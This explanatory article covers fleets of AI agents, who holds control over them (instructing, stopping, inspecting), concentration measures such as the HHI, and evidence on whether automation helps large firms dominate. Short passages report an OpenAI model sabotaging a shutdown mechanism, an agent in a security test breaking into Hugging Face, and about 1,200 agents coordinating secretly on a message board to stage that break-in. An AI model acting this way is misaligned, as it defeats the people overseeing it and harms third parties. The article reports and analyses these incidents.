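# Automation, industry concentration and the control of large fleets of AI agents

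## What is a fleet of AI agents, and what does it mean to control one?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little step-by-step human direction. Some agents are only software, such as a program that answers customers' emails and updates their records, while others drive a machine such as a truck. A fleet is a large number of agents that run under one operator's instructions, usually on the same software. A firm can get more work from its fleet by buying computing time or vehicles, without having to recruit anyone. Economists and AI researchers therefore ask whether this kind of automation will move more of the economy's work to a few large operators, and how that would affect safety and accountability. The answer depends a good deal on which company one counts as the operator, because different companies may own a fleet, give it tasks and write its software.

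### Agents and fleets

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, used four tests rather than propose a new definition. A product had to do most of its work without continuous human input. It had to pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls (requests to other programs, for instance to send a message) without step-by-step instructions. It had to be able to change things outside the conversation. It also had to handle loosely specified instructions across a range of related tasks.

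That last test would exclude a driverless truck, which does one job. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, and its example of independent execution is a partly self-driving car. On that view, a driverless truck has a narrow range but a great deal of independence. Independence is what matters for the question of who directs the work, so driverless trucks belong in the discussion.

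HubSpot sells marketing and sales software to businesses, and its customers can build agents by filling in a template of instructions, as Staufer and colleagues describe. The customer chooses which actions need a person's approval and which events, such as a change in a database, start an agent. The agents can then run in the background without anyone approving each step. A company with a few hundred of them working through its customer records has a fleet. Every HubSpot customer's fleet runs on OpenAI's models.

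The vehicle example is Aurora, a Pittsburgh company whose self-driving system, the Aurora Driver, combines hardware, software and data services. Aurora Innovation's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, describes a plan in two phases. At first, Aurora would own or lease the trucks and operate them itself. Later, customers or other firms would acquire, manage and maintain the trucks and subscribe to the Aurora Driver, probably for a fee per mile. Ownership of the trucks may then spread across many firms, while the driving software stays with Aurora. In February 2026 Aurora expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year and to begin the subscription service in 2027, according to *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) in the trade paper Transport Topics.

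### The layers of control

Operational control is the practical power to instruct, update, stop or withdraw agents, whoever owns them. Stopping an agent means halting it while it runs, and withdrawing it means removing the access or permission it would need to run again. Using any of these powers sensibly also requires some ability to inspect the agents, since a company that cannot see what its agents are doing will not know when to stop them.

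Five kinds of organisation may hold a part of this control:

- The computing supplier runs the chips and data centers.
- The developer builds and updates the model or driving system.
- The agent platform is the service through which customers create agents, give them permissions, assign them tasks and monitor them.
- The deployer puts agents to work for its own purposes or its customers'.
- The owner of the machines holds title to the trucks or other equipment. For agents that exist only as software, this layer mostly disappears into the computing supplier.

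Other authors divide the roles slightly differently. Shavit and colleagues call whoever builds and runs the application the "system deployer" and the party that sets its goals the "user". *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singaporean regulator IMDA, has six roles, including a separate one for firms that supply tools. IMDA split platform providers from application developers only in the May 2026 version, after more than 60 companies had commented on the framework.

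| Layer | Instruct | Update | Stop | Withdraw | Inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing supplier | No | Its own hardware | Jobs running on its chips | Closes a customer's account | Roughly which jobs are running |
| Developer | General behavior and limits, through training | The model or driving software | Any agent on a model it hosts | Ends a customer's access, or retires the model | The model itself, and part of its use downstream |
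| Agent platform | Templates and default settings | Tools, connections, safeguards | Agents on its service, singly or all at once | Closes accounts, retracts deployments | Activity logs, where it keeps them |
| Deployer | Goals, triggers, approval rules | Its own instructions and permissions | Its own agents, through the platform's controls | Revokes permissions, or changes supplier | Results, and whatever logs the platform provides |
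| Owner of the machines | Where and when a machine is available | Parts and maintenance | Takes a vehicle out of service | Sells the vehicle, or ends the subscription | The vehicle's physical condition |

The table describes typical arrangements, and contracts can shift any of these powers. The power to stop agents is the most widely shared, but parties further from the deployer have less precise control over what they stop. Of the 30 products in the Index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop an agent. A deployer may want to halt only the agent that is sending wrong invoices, but some business platforms could only stop every agent at once. A developer that shuts down a hosted model also stops the products other companies have built on it. Shavit and colleagues want computing suppliers to be a further backstop when a user will not or cannot turn off an agent that is doing harm. Suppliers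 would then need a rough idea of what their customers are running, which would reduce those customers' privacy.

Stopping an agent can itself do damage. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is halted after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting, and suggest that agents prepare a fallback before they begin. In this case the fallback could be a message to the people already invited, but an agent driving a truck at highway speed would need a much better one.

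US lawmakers have looked mainly to developers to control AI systems. OpenAI told them in a letter that it was building automated shutdown for its AI tools, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle's article *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. A bill then pending in the House of Representatives would let officials order AI firms to shut down models that endanger life or the economy.

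Such an order would be much less effective against an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission for each use. Once a deployer has its own copy, the developer can no longer stop or change that copy remotely. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a hosted model, the provider controls access and the customer may have little say over updates. It adds that open weights remove only one constraint. The deployer still needs computing power and engineers, and large organisations have more of both.

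Inspection is the power deployers most often lack. In the HubSpot case, Staufer and colleagues call the working agent a joint product of the platform and the business customer, in which neither fully controls or sees the other's part. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot examine the model. IMDA nevertheless holds deployers accountable for what their agents do. It advises them to demand logs and a separate identity for each agent from their suppliers. If they cannot get these, it advises them to narrow the agent's job or look for another product. Some companies avoid the problem by controlling several layers themselves. OpenAI, for example, builds the model behind ChatGPT Agent, runs the service and can see how customers use it.

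### How a fleet differs from a workforce

The operator of a software fleet can add a worker by starting another copy and paying for the computing, without having to find and train someone. Sharp and colleagues treat the number of agents as an advantage separate from how good each agent is, and compare running many of them to directing a distributed workforce. The studies they review give this some support. Performance on complex problems can improve as agents are added, with larger gains on harder tasks. But very similar agents produce overlapping outputs, and the gains may fall off sharply. A thousand copies working on one research question are therefore worth much less than a thousand researchers. Overlap matters less for routine work, where each copy handles a different invoice or load of freight.

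Copies also share one set of instructions. A trucking company that changes its rules on following distance has to persuade every driver to comply, whereas a software update changes every truck that installs it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for economists, argues that a firm can duplicate improvements across its agents in a way it never could with human know-how, much of which people cannot put into words. Mistakes can spread the same way. Human drivers make different errors at different times, and many of these cancel out, but a thousand copies may all make the same error in the same situation.

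The last difference concerns refusal. Employees can resign, strike, turn down an order they think is wrong or report it to someone outside. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work to some degree, while designers can in principle build agents with no inclination to shirk, which would remove much of the need for supervision. But agents do sometimes depart from what their operators want. Hadfield and Koh caution that developers cannot be sure what goal a trained system is pursuing, and they cite tests in which one OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. More recently, Deccan Chronicle reported that an OpenAI agent undergoing a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

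This is still a poor substitute for an employee's refusal. When a manager asks a thousand people to do something illegal, each of them decides separately whether to comply. Developers can train a model to decline harmful requests, and Shavit and colleagues think doing so may be important. But that refusal is a single design decision shared by every copy, and whoever controls updates can remove it from all of them.

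### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, machines or control. The simplest measure is the four-firm ratio, the combined share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000 for a single firm. The U.S. Department of Justice's page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives an example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. Squaring and adding the shares gives 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. US antitrust agencies generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

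Two markets can have the same four-firm ratio but different HHIs. The ratio is 100% in the Justice Department's example, and it would also be 100% if one firm had 97% of the market and three others had 1% each, but the HHI would then be 9,412. *1.5 Concentration and Market Shares*, a passage from older US merger guidelines, explains that the HHI gives extra weight to large shares by squaring them and also takes account of firms outside the top four.

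Suppose that 100 owners each have 1% of a country's driverless trucks. Each contributes 1² = 1, so the HHI for ownership is 100, and the four-firm ratio is 4%. The industry is very fragmented by both measures. But if every truck runs on one company's driving software, the HHI for software is 100² = 10,000, the highest possible value. Splitting that company into two equal firms would lower the software HHI only to 5,000, and even five equal firms would give 2,000, which is still highly concentrated by the US standard.

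Concentration therefore has to be measured layer by layer. U.S. antitrust practice already allows for this. Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's current merger guidelines, officials calculate product shares within a defined market, and trucks and driving software are different products. Identifying all the layers is harder. Aurora plans to depend on one supplier, AUMOVIO, for its next generation of self-driving hardware, so a customer that owned all its trucks would still rely on a hardware company it had not chosen.

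Software agents show a similar pattern, though there is no good data on their market shares. Nearly all of the 30 products in the Index rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If the 30 products had equal sales, their HHI would be 333. If the three model families split the same business equally, their HHI would be 3,333. These figures are illustrative, and they don't account for how easily customers can switch. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from different developers, which weakens any one developer's hold, however large its share. An HHI also measures only how a market is divided, not which of the powers in the table come with each share.

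### Winner-take-most, monopoly and size

A winner-take-most market is one in which one or two firms end up with most of the business while others survive with small shares. If one developer had 60% of driving software, a second had 25% and fifteen small ones had 1% each, the HHI would be 4,240. A monopoly has a single seller and an HHI of 10,000. Unlike a monopolist's customer, a truck owner in the first market can threaten to switch, provided that one of the smaller systems works on the same truck and roads.

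Neither term refers to a firm's size. A carrier with 10,000 trucks is a large company, but in a market of a million trucks it has a 1% share. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model in which AI makes it cheaper to run unrelated lines of business within one firm, until an economy of many specialised firms shifts suddenly to a few large firms active across many industries. Those firms could be enormous and still face rivals in each market they enter, and Hadfield and Koh warn against inferring market power from size alone. A firm with little revenue and few vehicles of its own can also supply the software that drives many trucks. Aurora's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $1 million, and in its subscription phase it does not intend to own or operate many vehicles, however many trucks its software drives.

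## Why might automation favor the largest operators?

Large firms may be able to automate more cheaply. Some costs of a machine or an agent, such as developing and testing it, stay the same however much work it does. A firm with more work can spread those costs over more tasks.

### Spreading a fixed cost

Suppose a unit of some service costs 10 to produce by hand. Automation cuts that to 6 but adds a fixed cost of 1,000,000 a year for engineers, testing and maintenance. Since it saves 4 on each unit, automation lowers a firm's total cost only if the firm produces more than 250,000 units a year. The table gives the average cost per unit for firms of four sizes. The last column gives the price of renting automation from a vendor, which is 8 a unit with no fixed charge.

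| Units a year | By hand | Own automation | Rented automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 250,000 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

Without the vendor, the firm making a million units has an average cost of 7, while the firm making 100,000 does best to keep working by hand at 10. The small firm's disadvantage of 3 comes from an economy of scale, a fall in cost per unit as output grows. Once the vendor appears, the small firm rents and its disadvantage falls to 1. The large firm keeps its own system, because owning is cheaper than renting for output above 500,000 units.

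The vendor now pays the fixed cost. If its costs are also 6 a unit plus 1,000,000 a year, it must sell 500,000 units to break even, which takes five customers of the smallest size. Twenty such customers could support at most four vendors. Renting can therefore keep many small operators in business while the supply of automation becomes concentrated.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how sharing computer vision systems between firms would affect automation. For 420 tasks that involve looking at things, such as checking luggage on an X-ray screen, they compared the cost of training a system with the wages it would save. If every firm had to train its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay that goes to work computer vision could do, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate none of it. If the firms in each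 narrowly defined industry shared their systems, the figure would rise from 10.8% to 96.7%. With one system per task for the whole US economy, it would be 99.6%.

These figures are calculated from a model that uses real wages and firm sizes, and even the highest amounts to less than 4% of all US pay. General-purpose agents also need less training for each new task, so the gap between building a system alone and sharing one is probably smaller for them. Reaching the 99.6% figure would require a single system for each task to serve the entire country. Small firms would gain a great deal from this, but they would all depend on the same supplier for that task.

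### Learning from production

A large operator may also improve its agents faster. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents generate data as they work, and the firm uses the data to train better agents. If those agents win the firm more business, they generate more data.

Firms have long used data in a similar way, for instance to forecast demand, but with diminishing returns. The millionth sales record adds little to the first hundred thousand. Hadfield and Koh think agents may be different because they can keep improving with more data than any person could absorb, and a firm can copy each improvement to its whole fleet. But Hadfield and Koh don't measure this effect, and experiments by Li and colleagues give reason for caution. On an image-sorting task with 500 categories, 1% more data raised the share of labor that a small system could replace by about 0.02%, compared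 with 0.006% for a larger system.

Extra data may be more useful where rare events matter. If trucks encounter a certain kind of accident once every ten million miles, a fleet that drives a hundred million miles a year will record about ten a year, while a fleet that drives one million will probably record none.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that the feedback loop has a threshold. If use improves a model strongly enough relative to how quickly data loses its value, the industry tends toward natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. The paper claims that AI developers have already crossed this threshold, as training shifted from fixed public datasets to human feedback and synthetic data. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Agent Index, where nearly all the products rely on three competing families of models, which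 is a concentrated supply but not a monopoly.

The benefit of the data also goes to whoever has the right to train on it, which may not be the firm that runs the machines. Suppose a hundred haulage companies use the same driving system and all send their data to its developer. The system improves equally for all of them, so the largest haulier gains no lead over the smallest, but a rival developer with fewer customers falls behind.

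### Moving into other industries

A firm has economies of scope when it can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. Hadfield and Koh see two ways agents could create them. Training in one field may carry over to another, so a system built to check insurance claims might need little extra work to check customs forms. Agents could also make it cheaper to manage unrelated lines of business within one company.

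They take the idea of a sudden shift to a few very broad firms from earlier work on internet conglomerates. Chen, Elliott and Koh (2020), in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, give each firm a set of scarce capabilities, which determine how well it competes in different markets. Logistics and payment processing might be two of them. Firms can merge, split up or acquire capabilities that no other firm holds, and an industry is stable when nobody can profit from any of these moves. Chen and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm in a stable industry. Both limits jump as different markets come to value more of the same capabilities. A gradual change in which capabilities markets value could therefore turn an economy of specialists into one of conglomerates quickly.

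This would happen with AI only if the capabilities stayed scarce. A conglomerate that entered a new market with an agent that anyone could rent would have no advantage over its competitors. It would need something they lacked, such as private data, an operating license or a better model that it kept for itself.

### What keeps firms from growing without limit

In 1933 the economist Frank Knight pointed out that the prospect of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Yet no single firm produces everything. The usual explanation, which goes back to Ronald Coase and others in the 1930s, is that people become harder to coordinate as a firm grows. Hadfield and Koh observe that many of the obstacles to coordination, such as slow communication, seem peculiar to humans. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly.

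Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show that it matters a great deal which abilities improve. They separate competence, or skill at the task itself, from coordination, the ability to work productively with others. In their introductory example, output per worker in a firm of m workers, human or AI, is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where L is the workers' competence and c is their coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. When c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker is highest at a size of

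m* = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

The best firm size is 6 workers when c is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95, and 174 when it is 0.99. Competence does not appear in this formula, so doubling every agent's skill doubles output per worker but gives the firm no reason to be larger. When c is above 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size.

Their general model has the same threshold. If the agents' coordination stays below it, the number of firms grows as the market expands, and each firm's share shrinks toward zero. Above the threshold, a single giant firm produces almost all the output of a very large market. In small markets, demand runs out before a giant can use its advantage, and firms made up entirely of people can survive. A dominant firm may also come to use fewer agents as they become more skilled, because fewer of them can supply the whole market.

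Imas and colleagues call the formula in their example a little ad hoc, and they stress that their results are scenarios, not forecasts. They also assume free entry, so even the largest firm makes no profit. In practice, a firm that had captured a market might be able to raise its prices.

Today's agents don't seem to have reached the threshold. Imas and colleagues judge them fairly poor at coordinating, citing tests in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. Those tests date from 2025, and models have improved since. But OpenAI, which has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, still finds it hard to get them to work together productively. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said in September 2026 that coordination among agents accounted for less than 10%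 of recent breakthroughs.

According to Imas and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other set up a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and organised a break-in at Hugging Face by 700 agents. They coordinated on a large scale, but they were acting on false beliefs about how the test would grade them instead of cleanly carrying out their tasks. An operator gains from size only if its agents coordinate on the work it gives them.

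### Headquarters and local managers

Even a firm with excellent agents might do better to let the people on the spot make decisions. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people who cannot easily put much of it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this argument if AI can collect that knowledge and process it centrally.

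The model has a headquarters and two local managers. In one example, the business is a café chain and each manager runs one café. The parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce together and divide the proceeds. Ownership matters because it determines what each party could do if they failed to agree. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone, which a manager who owns nothing could not do. The owner can therefore expect to keep more of what her effort earns, so she makes more effort.

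The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the ratio, from 0 to 1, of what a manager's extra effort yields when she works alone to what it yields when she works with headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join the business. Headquarters and two managers can join in six orders. A given manager joins last in two of them, and in one she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining three she joins before headquarters and adds only what she produces alone, since the model does not let the managers team up without headquarters. Her reward for extra effort is therefore 1/3 of what that effort adds in the full group, plus 1/6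 of what it adds when she works with only headquarters, plus 1/2 of what it adds when she works by herself.

Let v be the value of a little extra effort when she works with headquarters and one café. The full-group part is the same whoever owns the cafés, so the comparison comes down to the rest of her reward:

- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own café

The reward is larger under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. With α = 0.2 the threshold is 1.6, so joint direction must make effort more than 60% more productive. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so above the threshold all three parties invest more under central ownership, and the business as a whole is better off.

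The model so far assumes that headquarters can run a café as well as anyone, which Hayek denied. To represent his objection, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, her local knowledge, and assume that a café produces nothing without it. If she cannot hand this knowledge over, headquarters gains no leverage from owning the building. Its incentives are the same whether or not it owns the cafés, while the managers' incentives are weaker if they own nothing. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large λ is.

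AI reverses this result if it can turn the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can store and use. The know-how can then be transferred along with the café, so the 1 + 3α threshold applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's modern example is Walmart, whose head office can find patterns in sales data that once only a local shopkeeper would have noticed. A much older example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples.

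Having the information is of little use to a headquarters that cannot process it all. In the last version of the model there are N cafés, and headquarters can process only K of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the coordination gain needed to justify central ownership is about 2.49 if headquarters can process five cafés and about 1.24 if it can process all ten. AI that doubled headquarters' capacity would halve this threshold. But capacity has to grow with the number of cafés. With 100 cafés and a capacity of ten, the threshold would be about 12.

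### How far the argument reaches

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership is better if λ is above the threshold, but it can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough to outweigh the managers' reduced effort. The formula therefore cannot be used to identify the businesses in which local ownership will survive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that using one multiplier for every combination of assets is a strong assumption.

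More importantly for concentration, the model addresses who should own assets within one business and includes no competing café chain. A company could own all ten of its cafés, direct every detail from headquarters and still sell only 1% of a city's coffee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, but for that to happen, centrally run firms would also have to take business from less centralized ones. They consider the rise in US retail concentration alongside the spread of information technology consistent with their prediction, but accept that past trends may be a poor guide to the effects of more powerful AI.

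The model also assumes that control comes from ownership, but software can separate the two. Under a subscription like the one Aurora plans, the developer could handle much of the coordination that λ represents without buying any trucks. Ownership statistics would then not show the centralisation that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss several forces that work against centralization. Some knowledge may be hard to codify, especially knowledge of rare situations, for which there is little training data. Delay can also require local decisions. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make its own decisions, and some financial trading and military systems must respond within milliseconds. Contracts between machines, like those between people, will be incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, so a local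 agent may need the authority to act on its own. The law may also limit mergers or the pooling of data, or require a human to make certain decisions. They expect such cases to account for a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but not necessarily at a steady pace, since local decisions may be especially valuable in turbulent periods.

Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local managers. If they can download headquarters' expertise in purchasing or planning, independence becomes more attractive. In the model, a cheap agent that did a café's accounts and negotiated with its suppliers would raise α. If α went from 0.2 to 0.6, the two-café threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility but think central ownership will still prevail where coordination matters a great deal.

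Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a single strong agent often does better than a team of agents, and they take this as a point in favor of centralisation. Imas and colleagues cite some of the same research to explain why giant AI firms have not appeared. The two readings are compatible because they concern different kinds of central control. Problems within teams of agents are an obstacle for a company that hopes to grow by adding thousands of agents that depend on each other's work, but not for one that uses a single powerful system to plan for the whole company.

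### Why cheap agents might help small firms

Coase's theory also gives a reason to expect smaller firms. A firm does a job itself when directing its own staff costs less than finding an outside supplier, agreeing on terms and checking the work. AI could lower both kinds of cost. Firms should grow if it mainly lowers the cost of internal management, but buy more services and shrink if it mainly lowers the cost of dealing with outsiders.

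Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect the cost of dealing with outsiders to fall further in some industries, partly because suppliers' systems would need fewer connections. Twenty suppliers that all connect directly with each other need 190 links, but they need only 20 if each connects once to a shared protocol, a common standard through which agents request and deliver work. Agents can also write and repair much of the connecting software. Where knowledge changes quickly, as in medicine or law, a company would then do better to hire outside specialists, who spread the cost of staying current over many clients.

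Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use very similar arithmetic to argue for centralisation, since a headquarters that deals with each manager separately also replaces a web of links with one link per manager. The saving comes from having a hub, which can belong to one company that gives the orders or be an open standard that no company owns. Lower coordination costs alone do not determine which will happen, and an open standard may not stay open. Klein and Wieczorek list protocols becoming proprietary gatekeepers among the ways an industry could centralise again.

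Another demanding condition of Klein and Wieczorek's prediction is that the cost of checking a job must grow more slowly than the number of suppliers who work on it. If ten agents from ten firms handle an insurance claim and the customer receives the wrong amount, someone has to find out which agent made the mistake. When doubling the number of suppliers more than doubles the cost of such checks, it is cheaper to keep the whole job in one firm. They also expect consolidation in industries with stable knowledge, expensive equipment or strong network effects, in which a service becomes more useful to each customer as others join. Their case is theoretical, and they have an interest in it as the founders of Mantix, which builds infrastructure for this market.

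*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) similarly predicts that when agents make it cheaper to assemble a service from parts, more companies will specialise in the parts. This holds only if the parts are reliable. The paper also considers the opposite outcome, in which the most capable general models take over the specialists' functions.

There is some evidence that AI has helped new firms to start. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 12 million firms registered in China from 2021 to 2024. It divided the country into cells of about 5 square kilometers and used AI patents filed between 2010 and 2019 as a sign of local expertise. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, cells with such patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells in the same city. The total gain was roughly 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in China. Small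 firms, with registered capital below 1 million yuan, account for the whole increase, while the number of new large firms fell. The new firms had fewer shareholders, and more of their founders were starting a first business.

Areas with many patents unrelated to AI saw no comparable rise, which makes a general boom in innovative districts a less likely explanation. Cai and colleagues conclude that generative AI has favored competition. However, their data cover new registrations, and concentration could still rise if most of the new small firms stay tiny or soon close. The study also covers an early period, when people used AI more as an assistant than as a fleet of agents.

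Small firms like these will mostly rent their agents, so how well they can compete depends heavily on the rental price. Klein and Wieczorek warn that the suppliers of models and cloud computing may end up in winner-take-most markets even as the number of firms using their products grows. In the invented example, competition could force a vendor that sells a million units to cut its price to 7, which would leave the small firm with no cost disadvantage. A vendor with no competitors could charge just under 10. The small firm would still rent, but its costs would again be almost 3 a unit higher than its large rival's.

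## Have firms that automated come to dominate their industries?

When automation has a fixed cost, large firms have a reason to adopt it first, but cheap rental helps small firms keep up. Most of the evidence on which effect has been stronger concerns industrial robots. Large manufacturers have been far more likely than small ones to buy robots, and firms that bought them have usually grown faster than their competitors. Most studies suggest that robots have also made whole industries more concentrated, but this is less certain. A study of individual US plants found the opposite in its first version and a different result again in its published version.

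### Three explanations for the same pattern

Suppose the largest furniture maker in a country has robots and its small competitors have none. The robots may have cut its costs and let it take business from the others. The firm may instead have already been large and bought robots because it had enough work to justify the fixed cost. Or something else, such as unusually good managers, may have caused it both to grow and to automate.

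The first two explanations can both be true, since a firm that automates because it is large may then grow larger. But if only the second or third holds, robots didn't make the firm dominant, and cheaper robots would not make the industry more concentrated. Comparing firms with and without robots cannot distinguish the three explanations. Researchers need to know at least what happened after firms automated, and preferably to find firms that automated for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

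### Robots and concentration in US manufacturing

Firooz, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, compared 12 US manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018. They measured each industry's robot density (robots per thousand workers) and the share of sales that went to the top 1% of listed firms, which averaged about 31%. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and for events that affected every industry in the same year. A doubling of robot density was associated with a rise of about 1.5 percentage points in the top firms' share of sales, but with no clear change in their share of employment.

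A third cause could still explain this result. For example, a new product design might help the leading firm win customers and also be easier for robots to assemble. To reduce this problem, Firooz and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects robot use in a US industry but has no other connection with how concentrated the industry is. They chose the density of robots a year earlier in the same industry in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which adopted robots before the United States did, partly because their populations were aging faster. They predicted US robot density from the European figures, then compared concentration with the predicted density instead of the actual one. This removes the influence of anything that affected robots and concentration only in the United States.

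In the instrumental-variable estimate, a doubling of robot density was associated with a rise of about 2.6 points. The paper's headline figure of 9 points is for an increase of one standard deviation, which in these data means roughly ten times as many robots per worker.

The European figures, used as an instrument, predict American robot use only weakly, although the link between robot use and sales concentration still holds in a test designed for weak instruments. A more serious problem is that the instrument may not be independent of US concentration. A worldwide change in an industry could increase both robot use in Europe and concentration in the United States. European firms with robots might also drive weaker competitors out of world markets, including American ones. For these reasons, Firooz and colleagues say that their estimates are not direct evidence of cause and effect. The sample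 is also small and leaves out private companies.

They also built a model to see whether the fixed-cost mechanism could produce the pattern. In the model, using robots lowers a firm's cost per unit but adds a fixed cost in every period. The fixed cost is partly random, so some small firms automate, but large ones are more likely to. When the price of robots falls, firms that already use them, which are mostly large, cut their costs and expand. But some medium-sized firms also start using robots and win back part of the market.

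When Firooz and colleagues fit the model to US manufacturing, the first effect is stronger. A 40% fall in robot prices, roughly the actual fall over two decades, accounts for 49% of the rise in sales concentration. The mechanism could therefore be large enough to matter, but they assume it in the model, so their result cannot prove that it operated. The rise was modest, with the average four-firm ratio in manufacturing going from about 40.5% in the late 1990s to 43.5% in 2012. If robots became cheap enough for most medium-sized firms to use, the second effect could become stronger than the first, and further price falls could reduce concentration.

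Hubmer and Restrepo's *Not a Typical Firm* (2021) uses a similar model in which firms pay a fixed cost to automate each task. Large firms automate more tasks as equipment gets cheaper. This would explain why workers' share of income has fallen in US manufacturing and retail as a whole while rising at the typical firm.

### Which European firms gained

Industry averages don't show which firms gained. *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner, 2020) uses the accounts of manufacturers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden from 2004 to 2013. It ranks firms within each country and industry by their starting productivity, sales or markup (a product's price divided by the cost of making one more unit). It then examines how firms at each rank changed over five years as their industry installed more robots.

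When an industry's robot stock doubled, productivity rose by about 1.3% among the fifth of firms that were already most productive, but did not clearly change among the rest. The tenth of firms with the highest markups raised them by about 3%, while most other firms' markups fell. Sales fell by about 5% in the smallest tenth of firms and rose by about 3.6% among firms between the 80th and 90th percentiles. The estimated increase for the largest tenth was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These results fit large firms pulling away from small ones better than they fit a single leader taking over the market.

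Südekum and colleagues knew how many robots each industry had, but not which firms owned them. They could not reliably identify firms that entered or left the market, so they studied only those that survived each five-year period. They also used robot installations in the United States, Britain and some other countries as an instrument. With it, the estimates for the most productive firms and those with the highest markups stayed positive but were no longer statistically significant. The study is fairly good evidence that gaps between firms widened more where there were more robots, but weaker evidence that the robots caused this.

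*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) identified robot buyers by combining a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files. It found that 598 of 55,390 French manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These buyers were about 1% of the firms but had 20% of the employment. The table, from the paper's online appendix, gives the proportion of buyers by firm size.

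| Workers in 2010 | Number of firms | Share that bought robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 5,000 | 21 | 57.1% |
| 250 to 5,000 | 1,114 | 15.2% |
| 10 to 250 | 19,975 | 1.9% |
| 10 or fewer | 34,280 | 0.1% |

Over the five years, value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew about 20% more at firms that bought robots than at similar firms that did not, and hours worked grew about 11% more. When Acemoglu and colleagues weighted each firm by its employment, these figures fell to about 9% and 5%, which suggests that smaller buyers grew by a larger percentage than bigger ones.

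To see whether this growth came at other firms' expense, they measured how much each firm's products overlapped with those of robot buyers. A rise of 10 percentage points in adoption by competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in a firm's employment and a 2.1% fall in its value added, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Exporters that bought robots also lowered their prices, as one would expect if robots cut costs and the buyers used the savings to win customers.

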